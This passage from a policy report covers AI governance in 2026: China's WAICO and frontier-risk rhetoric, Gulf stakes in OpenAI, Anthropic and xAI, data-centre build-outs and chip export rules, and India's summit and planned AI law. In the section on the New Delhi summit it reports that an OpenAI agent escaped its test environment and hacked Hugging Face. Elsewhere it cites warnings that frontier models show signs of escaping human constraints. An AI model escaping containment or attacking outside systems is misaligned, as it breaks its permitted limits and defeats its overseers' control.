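The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was worthwhile, but it applies to armed forces and does not restrict AI developers.

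At the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, the leaders endorsed an AI initiative that both the United States and China could accept, mostly because it dealt with growth, skills and infrastructure. Xi used the same meetings to promote WAICO. China took over as APEC chair in 2026, and the leaders are due to meet in Shenzhen in November.

Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Earlier that month, Reuters quoted him as saying he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

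A deal could in principle meet that condition, since guardrails that China also accepted would not put the United States behind. But each side would need to check that the other was complying, and neither wants foreign inspectors to have access to its model weights.

China's official warnings about AI have become much stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

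Qiushi's editors choose very carefully what to print, so the essay shows at least that party officials are now allowed to say such things openly. It is not a policy, and the same worry could justify a treaty with Washington, tighter control of Chinese companies, or a bigger role for a Chinese-led organisation.

### Sharing benefits or gaining influence?

China's state broadcaster presents WAICO as a response to developing countries that want to close the digital divide (CGTN, 2026). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* is more sceptical and treats it as a counterweight to Western rule-making. A stronger sceptical view is that China also gains influence over everyone else's rules while its own developers do as they like.

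Motives are a poor way to choose between these two accounts, because both can be true. A government may train Kenyan engineers out of goodwill and also hope they will buy Chinese products, and the engineers are equally well trained either way. Checking each account's predictions against the evidence is more useful.

Chinese companies give away models close to the frontier, as one would expect if China mainly wants to share the benefits of AI. These models are worth far more to most countries than a seat at a summit. The companies have commercial reasons for releasing them, such as winning users who can't or won't pay for a Chinese cloud service, but the state has let them continue when it could have stopped them.

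Registration and the 95 percent refusal rule restrict Chinese developers more tightly than any rule American companies face at home, so the sceptics are wrong to call Chinese developers unconstrained. However, the Chinese government wrote these rules mainly to protect political order and has exported them only by accident.

The sceptics have the better case on frontier risk. A government that put the management of catastrophic risk first would be expected to make some sacrifices for it. It could make Z.ai, which signed the pledge at the Seoul summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined later, publish the safety frameworks they promised. It could also let foreign testers examine a model before its weights are released, or hold back a model that failed a test. China has not visibly done any of these, and WAICO's listed functions would not require it to. The Qiushi essay makes such a step easier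 to imagine than it was a year ago. It would most likely appear in the planned AI law, because a legal requirement to test models for safety before releasing their weights would bind Moonshot and Alibaba, whereas WAICO cannot bind them.

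## Gulf states: money, electricity and sites for data centres

Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined WAICO. Both have built their AI plans around American companies, which want the Gulf's money, electricity, and land where a government can approve a data centre quickly. The Gulf states need advanced chips, and the American government decides whether they get them.

### Stakes in three rival developers

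Frontier developers spend heavily before their models earn the money back. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute in spring 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Gulf governments want to move their wealth out of oil, and their funds can invest billions of dollars in one company.

The UAE's main investor is MGX, which the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX and controls G42. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, have also bought stakes. Each amount below is the total that round raised from all investors.

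| Investor | Developer | Recent funding rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | $122 billion, March 2026 (co-led) |
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | $30 billion, February 2026 (co-led); $65 billion, May 2026 |
| MGX (UAE) | xAI | $20 billion, January 2026 |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | $13 billion, September 2025; $30 billion, February 2026; $65 billion, May 2026 |
| QIA (Qatar) | xAI | $20 billion, January 2026 |
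| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $20 billion, January 2026 |

NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* gives the MGX dates, and Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* gives the dates for QIA's Anthropic stake. The March round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

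Humain put $3 billion into xAI, which became 0.24 percent of SpaceX when Elon Musk's rocket company absorbed xAI, according to Haqqin's *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска*. That implies a value of

$3 billion ÷ 0.0024 = $1.25 trillion

for the merged company, and a shareholder with 0.24 percent has practically no say in it. MGX's stake in Anthropic is larger. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's profit at $20 billion when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November. If Anthropic was still worth the $965 billion of its May round, the profit alone equals about 2 percent of the company.

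Reports of these deals mention no board seats or special voting rights for the Gulf investors. The Anthropic shares that a Mubadala company bought for about $500 million from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024 carried no votes. By contrast, Microsoft has a $1.5 billion stake in G42 and a seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

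Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds. Dario Amodei explained the change of mind in a memo to staff that Wired obtained in July 2025. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company, and wanted any deals to be purely financial.

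That soft power depends on how easily a developer could find the money elsewhere. MGX plans to invest about $10 billion a year, which is about 4 percent of the $237 billion raised in the four 2026 rounds in the table. Other investors could probably have supplied that amount, perhaps at a lower share price. A listed company can also sell shares to the public, so Anthropic needs any single fund less than it did in 2025. MGX's new $49 billion fund also includes money from institutions in Asia, Europe and North America. They would object if MGX used their money for Emirati foreign policy and lost it.

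### Electricity and speed

While American developers wait for grid connections, state-backed companies in the UAE plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the electricity demand together. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) argues that competitors will find this coordination harder to copy than cheap energy.

The UAE does not have much power standing idle, though. A gigawatt (GW) of computing that runs all year uses

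1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours,

which is almost three times what all the country's data centres used in 2025. The five gigawatts that the UAE plans for its main AI campus would use about a quarter as much as the whole country does now.

The UAE is building more generating capacity. One $6.1 billion project combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to deliver a constant 1 GW from 2027, and a new 1 GW gas plant will supply data centres. The UAE does not yet let companies sign their own contracts with renewable power producers, which is an obstacle for developers with climate targets.

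### How many chips a gigawatt runs

A common rule of thumb allows 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each advanced chip, including cooling and networking. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it would run

1,000,000 ÷ 2 = 500,000 to 1,000,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 667,000 chips.

Current hardware needs more power than that. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. Humain's latest order works out at 2.3 kilowatts for each B300 chip and 3.3 for each next-generation Vera Rubin chip (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). At Humain's rates, a gigawatt runs about 430,000 B300 chips or 300,000 Vera Rubin chips. A gigawatt still provides more computing than before, because each new chip is much faster.

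A finished 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi would be about the same size as xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated that month that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts (MW) for its computers alone.

### Announced, under construction and running

The UAE–US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is supposed to reach 5 GW. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first 200 MW were almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

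| Project | Announced | Under construction | Running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | 1 GW, of which 200 MW almost finished | None confirmed |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Up to 250 MW planned over two to three years | Part or all of an initial 25 MW |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW | None, first capacity due late 2027 |
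| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | None reported | None reported |

The UAE's AI minister has said the entire 5 GW campus will cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which is far more plausible because the chips for 5 GW would cost about $65 billion even at $30,000 each.

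Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain aims for 1.7 GW in 2027 and 3 GW by 2030, but has switched on only a small fraction of that. In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that their first computers were running (The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026)). Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إيه إم دي» تطوران بنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بـ250 ميغاواط في السعودية* (2026) gives the initial deployment as 25 MW, less than 3 percent of Colossus 2. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the Saudi cluster AMD's largest outside the United States for inference, meaning answering users rather than training models.

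Humain also has to find customers. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for half of the 100 MW under construction at Oxagon, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). An unnamed American client is due to get 50 MW of the new Nvidia chips from June 2027, but the companies have not signed final agreements. The state is helping with the cost. In November the oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain, and a government infrastructure fund has agreed to lend up to $667 million for chips and power lines (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*).

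### Missiles and drones

For years the Gulf states promoted themselves to investors as a safe place in a dangerous region. War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

Iran has made clear that AI sites are targets. In March its Revolutionary Guards named facilities linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, according to ifeng's *中东战火波及AI基建*. In April the Iranian armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. Saudi Arabia is exposed too. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people on 10 October.

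The UAE is redesigning the campus. The first phase will go ahead with extra protection, but the rest will probably become a network of smaller sites across the country, some underground. Officials are planning interceptors and jamming equipment, and are considering mountain bunkers for the most sensitive data. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

The UAE can protect itself by spreading its chips across more sites, but each additional site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Spreading out also makes the UAE less suitable for training a frontier model, because a large training run works best when the chips are close together. A company can still answer users' questions from many separate buildings.

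### How American chips reach the Gulf

In May 2025 the UAE and the United States reached a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle the rest. One year's chips, at 2.3 kilowatts each, would need more power than Stargate UAE's full capacity. In return, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

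A rule of July 2026 sets out how the chips get there, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

1. An exporter that wants to ship advanced chips to an ordinary company in the UAE must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department.
2. A company in the UAE can instead ask BIS to approve it as a recipient. The commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and decides within 30 days. They consider American security interests and how well the company has complied with export rules.
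3. An approved company can receive chips without a licence, provided that every end user is approved as well.

The rule approved Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) with their subsidiaries. Anthropic and MGX are not on the list, although BIS says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. BIS also has an officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop people smuggling the goods onward.

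G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or are approved again. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how the two companies could meet it. Incorporating in Delaware might be enough, or the US government might require an American majority owner.

Saudi Arabia has no comparable exemption, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so Humain depends on licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 2.3 kilowatts each, those chips would need about 80 megawatts.

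### Ties to China

American officials worried for years that chips in the Gulf would end up helping China. By 2024, shortly before Microsoft invested in it, G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. Saudi money has gone to both the American and Chinese sides. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Aramco, invested in the Chinese developer Z.ai in 2024, and Aramco now owns almost half of Humain.

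A Chinese company does not need to import a chip if it can rent one in Riyadh. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre that rents Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

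12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The limit allows far too few chips to train a frontier model. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the exporter must apply for a licence. The limit applies to the combined total for data centres that operate as one, so a company can't get around it by renting 700 chips in each of ten linked buildings.

### The Gulf's own models and rules

Both countries also train models, though none is at the frontier. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM. The UAE has Falcon, the Arabic model Jais and K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in September 2025. The first K2 Think was adapted from an Alibaba model, so the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China evidently did not stop its researchers from using Chinese open weights.

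These models give a government a backup if an American company withdraws its service. They also let the government decide what a chatbot tells its citizens, and a weaker model is often good enough for that.

The UAE governs AI mostly through guidance. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let some foreign customers keep data in Saudi data centres under their own country's law. The draft would waive some Saudi rules to attract developers, whereas the EU imposes duties on developers in return for access to its territory. A country competing for data centres has little reason to add a safety requirement that its neighbour doesn't have.

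### Who has leverage over whom

Hosting data centres gives a country some power. Once OpenAI serves customers from Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could cut the electricity or delay the next building. EnterpriseAM adds that the UAE has invested in American AI companies that help keep the US stock market up, and that G42's shareholders Microsoft and Silver Lake have influence in Washington. The UAE also hosts US military bases and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. CoinGape reports that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon owns 49 percent of a holding company of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business tied to Donald Trump.

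Gulf money may affect the pace of AI more in the United States than in the Gulf. MGX was one of the first four shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build data centres in the United States. In October 2025 it also joined a group that agreed to buy the American operator Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. WAM reports that MGX's portfolio companies expected to have more than 8 GW under contract worldwide by the end of 2026. That is more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus would provide, and some of the sites are beyond the range of Iranian missiles.

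But Washington can stop the supply of chips, and American companies will run most of the machines. If the UAE seized a data centre, it would have hardware that ages quickly and no legal way to replace it. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which is the clearest sign that the UAE depends more on the United States than the reverse. No American developer is known to have considered giving a Gulf state anything comparable.

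A sale would damage G42's business as well as Emirati pride. G42 offers governments "sovereign AI", meaning computing that stays under their own legal control, but American authorities with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever those companies store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

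The UAE has used its leverage mainly to get chips, with some success. It lobbied for years for easier access, and the US Commerce Department said it changed its policy because of Emirati support in the war and trade between the two countries. The published terms give the UAE no say in how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

### Has any Gulf government changed a developer's decisions?

There is no well-documented case of a Gulf government getting a frontier developer to weaken a safety test, hold back a model or change what it tells users elsewhere. However, much of this influence would be private, because a fund would not publicise asking a chief executive for a favour.

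Gulf states have visibly changed where developers build and whose money they accept. Anthropic dropped a policy that it had justified on moral grounds, and OpenAI chose Abu Dhabi for its first Stargate site outside the United States. Both are changes in conduct, the third of the four levels of evidence. But Anthropic changed its policy because it needed capital, and there is no sign that any Gulf state demanded the change.

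In future, Gulf governments are most likely to influence the content of models' answers, because they can ask for changes as customers. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production, and Abu Dhabi investment bodies made further agreements with OpenAI that cover public administration (UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026)). If an Emirati ministry wanted a chatbot that avoided criticism of the ruling families, OpenAI could add a filter for that ministry without changing the model everyone else uses.

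## India: a large market, a summit and rules in preparation

India has more potential users than any other country open to American AI companies, though it lacks the Gulf's ready capital and has no frontier developer. In February 2026 Sam Altman said that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, more than in any country except the United States. Anthropic says India is also Claude's second-largest market.

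Many of these people pay nothing. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest subscription, and Google gave customers of the phone company Jio 18 months of Gemini. If India shut these companies out, they would lose future customers more than present income, so exclusion is a weaker threat in India than in the EU. Still, Indian demand has changed what OpenAI sells. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Go for India without any request from Indian officials, launched it there in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, and made it available worldwide the following January.

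India's technology industry employs more than six million people, according to the Financial Express, and AI developers want its engineers as partners. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* reports that OpenAI signed a deal with the Tata Group and Anthropic signed one with Infosys during the February summit. But Indian outsourcing firms increasingly build their services on American models, so a dispute that cut off access would hurt them quickly.

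India's public digital systems may give it more practical leverage. More than a billion people have an Aadhaar identity number, and the UPI payment system handles over 20 billion transactions a month. The central bank supervises UPI, so it could decide when an AI agent may spend money without its owner's approval. A developer that wanted its agents to shop for Indians would have to build in any approval step the bank required.

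### Whose $200 billion?

Google has promised $15 billion over five years for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft has promised $17.5 billion by 2029 for cloud and AI in India. Amazon has promised $35 billion by 2030, but that covers all its Indian businesses. Alphabet is also paying for fibre-optic cables between India and the United States, according to Axios (2026).

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives the summit's own, larger figure of over $200 billion in investment announcements. Most of this was Indian money, since two conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $110 billion over seven years and $100 billion by 2035 respectively. Together they would spend roughly $26 billion a year, about 4 percent of the $630 billion that American technology giants expected to spend in 2026.

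In the same month, the Indian government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. India is competing for data centres, as the Gulf states are, and has attached no safety conditions to them.

### What governments signed in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit drew about 600,000 visitors, and more than 100 countries sent delegations. It was the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country. Its organisers arranged it around "people, planet and progress", with seven working groups.

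Counts of the signatories differ because countries kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations at the summit's close. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that three more countries had joined by 24 February. Its 91 "nations" evidently include the two organisations. Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all signed.

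The United States and Britain had refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris a year earlier. The United States signed in New Delhi, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

The declaration published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. In it, governments "take note" of most of the summit's initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a platform for sharing successful uses. In diplomacy, that phrase implies neither approval nor a promise to act.

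### What companies promised

Thirteen developers signed the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian start-up Sarvam. They made two promises, which The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) sets out:

1. By the next summit, in June 2027, they will publish statistics on how people use their systems, drawn from anonymised data.
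2. They will evaluate their models in a selection of languages and cultural settings. Each company chooses the languages, the tests and the models.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the second promise the first of its kind. For some signatories, though, neither promise required much change. Anthropic had been publishing usage statistics for a year, and the previous November OpenAI had released a set of 2,278 test questions in twelve languages used in India. OpenAI said it started with India partly because of the size of the market there, so commercial interest had led to some of this testing before the summit.

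Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the promises as "a pair of safety commitments". That description is generous, because a company can keep the language promise by measuring how well its model answers medical questions in Tamil, without checking whether the model refuses to help with a biological weapon in Tamil. Safeguards fail more often outside English, so testing refusals too would have been a natural addition.

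### Did the summit drop frontier risk?

The word "safety" occurs 15 times in the Bletchley summit's declaration, 14 times in Seoul's, six times in Paris's and never in New Delhi's, according to a count by Singh and colleagues. The words "risk" and "frontier" don't occur in the New Delhi text either. The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" became a section on "Secure and Trusted AI".

Some critics had expected this. Before the summit, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the discussion group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that its seven themes risked diluting what Bletchley had started. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, replied that safety was still on the agenda but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He also said that the worst fears had not come true over the previous two years, but five months later an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment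 and hacked Hugging Face.

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who co-chaired the working group, answered the critics in June. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he argues that extinction is the wrong subject to start with for countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling. A government about to use AI in its clinics first needs to know whether it works there. His group therefore produced the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and tools for such settings, and a guidance note on national policy, which 22 countries endorsed. Ravindran believes almost none of them would have supported a prescriptive text.

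Ravindran also says more than 60 percent of the summit's events dealt with such matters. But that figure includes sessions on access and cross-border collaboration, so it shows little about how much time went to dangerous capabilities.

He has a good case that the summit worked on safety in a broad sense. A clinic that relies on a model's bad advice in Bhojpuri has a safety problem, and earlier summits had neglected such problems. The critics' narrower complaint still stands, because no agreed text from New Delhi deals with a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon. The organisers could have kept one paragraph on that without giving up anything on health care. Ravindran acknowledges that the Trusted AI Commons also lacks the money to develop its own tests. Two companies, which he did not name, declined to sign the commitments.

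### Does India change the question?

In Tran's theory, India gains influence from such events by changing what governments think the problem is, whereas Singapore writes procedures that others can adopt. Tran calls India's approach "normative intermediation". Tran argues that once enough governments treat AI as a matter of development, powerful states have to adopt that language to look legitimate. The main example is the G20 summit that India hosted in 2023, after which wording about development entered negotiations on AI.

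Such wording appears in the Paris statement of 2025, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue began their 2026 list of common ground with AI's promise for development. In October 2026 the World Bank devoted its annual World Development Report to AI in poorer countries. It recommended relying first on voluntary standards and existing laws. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said this resembled what India had proposed, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*.

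But the later texts would probably have mentioned development even if India had said nothing, because most developing countries wanted this language and the UN was using it long before India's campaign. The UN's 2015 development agenda had "people", "planet" and "prosperity" as headings. The United States put sustainable development in the title of its UN resolution on AI in March 2024, and China's resolution that July was about capacity-building.

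The phrase "digital public infrastructure", which India particularly promoted, is a better test. It describes shared systems like Aadhaar and UPI. India got the G20 to endorse the idea in 2023, and the UN's Global Digital Compact included it a year later. This supports Tran, though for payment and identity systems rather than frontier models. The UN co-chairs' four points on AI contain no phrase so closely associated with India, and one of those points, human rights, is missing from the New Delhi declaration.

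The American signature in New Delhi is also weak support for the theory. India skillfully found wording that Washington and Beijing could both accept, but neither had to change its policy. Showing that India's efforts made the difference in the 2023 example would require a full causal theory, which Tran does not claim to offer.

India has since moved back towards the older subject of AI risk. At the launch of the World Bank's report, Krishnan said that people now described existential risks far more explicitly than when the report was written. At the same event, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would prepare a law.

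### Guidelines, a safety institute and auditors

India had until then relied on guidance and on laws written for other purposes.

| Date | Measure | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | AI Governance Guidelines | Nobody |
| February 2026 | Rules on AI-generated content | Online platforms |
| November 2026 | CERT-In audit guidelines | Accredited auditors |
| Promised for November 2026 | Consultation paper on an AI law | Nobody |

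A committee led by Ravindran drafted the 2025 guidelines, which contain seven principles and recommendations in six areas. The guidelines leave enforcement mostly to existing laws and each industry's regulators, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). In April 2026 the ministry set up two bodies that the guidelines had recommended, Mint reports. The AI Governance and Economic Group coordinates ministries and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee gives technical advice, but neither can give orders to developers.

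The February rules are stricter, but they concern content. Platforms must label AI-generated material and remove unlawful items within three hours of a government or court order, according to Mint's *AI Summit* (2026).

India also has an AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. It is a network of universities and research bodies rather than a laboratory like Britain's, and much of its work is on subjects such as deepfake detection and bias. It is not publicly known to have tested a frontier model before release. In October 2026 the Hindustan Times still ran an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs an Indian technology company, told Business Standard that independent testing was more urgent than another set of principles.

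On 4 November CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, published 107 pages of guidelines for auditing AI systems. Under the guidelines, according to Mint, companies should report AI security breaches within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Auditors place each system in one of four tiers, from low to critical, using eight factors such as the severity of possible harm. The guidelines nominally cover the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but they legally bind only CERT-In's accredited auditors.

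The guidelines could still affect developers indirectly. In a mandatory cybersecurity audit of an Indian bank, the auditor can ask how the bank logs what its chatbot does, and the bank may have to get the answer from OpenAI. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation doubts that the guidelines will achieve much, because non-binding guidelines rarely have a major impact on an industry.

The six-hour and 180-day rules are older than the guidelines. CERT-In set them for cybersecurity in general in April 2022, in binding directions that already covered attacks on AI systems. The six-hour deadline is far shorter than New York's 72 hours or the five days that the EU's Code allows for a cybersecurity breach. It gives the agency an early warning, but a company will seldom know much about the cause by then.

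### A law that might require proof before release

In July, Krishnan said that India might need a dedicated AI law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month.

Officials described some of the options in NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*. One would require the developer of a very capable model to demonstrate adequate safeguards before releasing it. Another would require tests in a closed environment first, and a third would restrict certain functions or users. The officials, who had followed the American restriction of two Anthropic models in June, noted that Washington had used executive powers, whereas India would need a statute.

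The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December. An official told Hindustan Times (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*) that each time the ministry got it ready, something new happened, and that "we can't have a law which is at standstill". The latest additions concerned advanced models and encryption, after Anthropic published a new method that quantum computers might use to attack codes designed to resist them.

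A consultation paper is meant to ask questions, so this is a weak reason for holding one back. The ministry also plans to set only general principles and leave the details to regulators such as the central bank, which should make the paper easier to finish. An official explained in Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* that strict rules from the ministry would affect every industry at once.

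That division of labour works well for a bank's credit software. The telecoms regulator has already proposed making phone companies responsible for the AI they use, including AI bought from suppliers. But no industry regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before it is deployed, which is when a developer would have to prove its safeguards. Unless the new law gives someone that job, nobody will enforce the strictest option officials have suggested.

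### Where to draw the line

The law would also need to define a frontier model. Counting the operations used in training is simplest, because a developer knows the number in advance. Sarvam's largest published model uses about 10 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 12 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

That is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. India could adopt the same threshold now without burdening its own start-ups. But, as in the EU, the threshold would miss some powerful models that use few parameters per token. NDTV suggests that India may also need to assess capabilities, because computing power does not capture every risk.

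A threshold based on capabilities would more closely match the government's concerns, such as a model that finds flaws in critical software. But someone has to test for those capabilities, and the results are available only after training. India would need a much stronger safety institute to run the tests, or it would have to accept the developers' own results. If the definition is too broad, university researchers would also have to prove that harmless models are safe.

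Mangalwedhe would avoid the problem for now by regulating uses such as hiring and credit, since India mostly deploys other countries' models. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants a regulator that could delay an unsafe release. Padmanabhuni has the stronger argument on frontier risk, because a model could help someone attack a power grid even if no Indian company has deployed it.

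### Open weights and home-grown models

Krishnan warns that foreign companies may train their proprietary models on Indian data. The government therefore encourages open-weight models that Indian organisations can run themselves, and is funding domestic ones.

The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years, or about $1.25 billion at the time. Anthropic was spending at least that much on compute every month in spring 2026. By early 2026, the mission had made more than 38,000 chips available to start-ups and researchers at around 115 rupees an hour. Officials were aiming for 100,000 by the end of the year, but in October the government expected a total of just over 50,000, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*.

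These chips are enough to build useful models for Indian languages, which foreign developers have less reason to perfect. But the chips are imported, so India still depends on foreign suppliers. The ministry promises a plan for Indian-made chips that can run models, though not train them.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps both its patients' data and its access to the model. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and India has banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020 on security grounds. It has been more relaxed about Chinese models, and in January 2025 Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's on Indian servers. Using such models makes sense for translation or farming advice, where a model some months behind the frontier works well enough.

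It makes less sense for cyber defence, where the attacker may have the newest model. Ravindran points out that India has to rely on someone else's frontier model to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. He would like India to become the third country to build such models. Failing that, he suggests that India use access to its market as leverage in talks with other governments rather than with companies.

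The planned law could make the open-weight policy harder to carry out. OpenAI has customers and partners in India, so it would probably supply proof of its safeguards if asked, and it already prepares much of that proof for the EU and California. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights online and has no office in India could ignore the request. India would then have to either ban a model that its hospitals might be running or exempt it from the rule.

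## American controls on chips, models and trade, and the leverage other states hold

In June 2026 companies in India and Europe lost access overnight to two of Anthropic's strongest models because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. No foreign government has ever cut off access to a frontier model worldwide. The American government also decides which foreign data centres can get advanced chips, and it has threatened tariffs against governments that regulate American technology companies. Other states control things that American developers need, such as Dutch machines and Chinese metals, but most of them would seriously harm themselves by withholding them.

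### Chips that stay under American law

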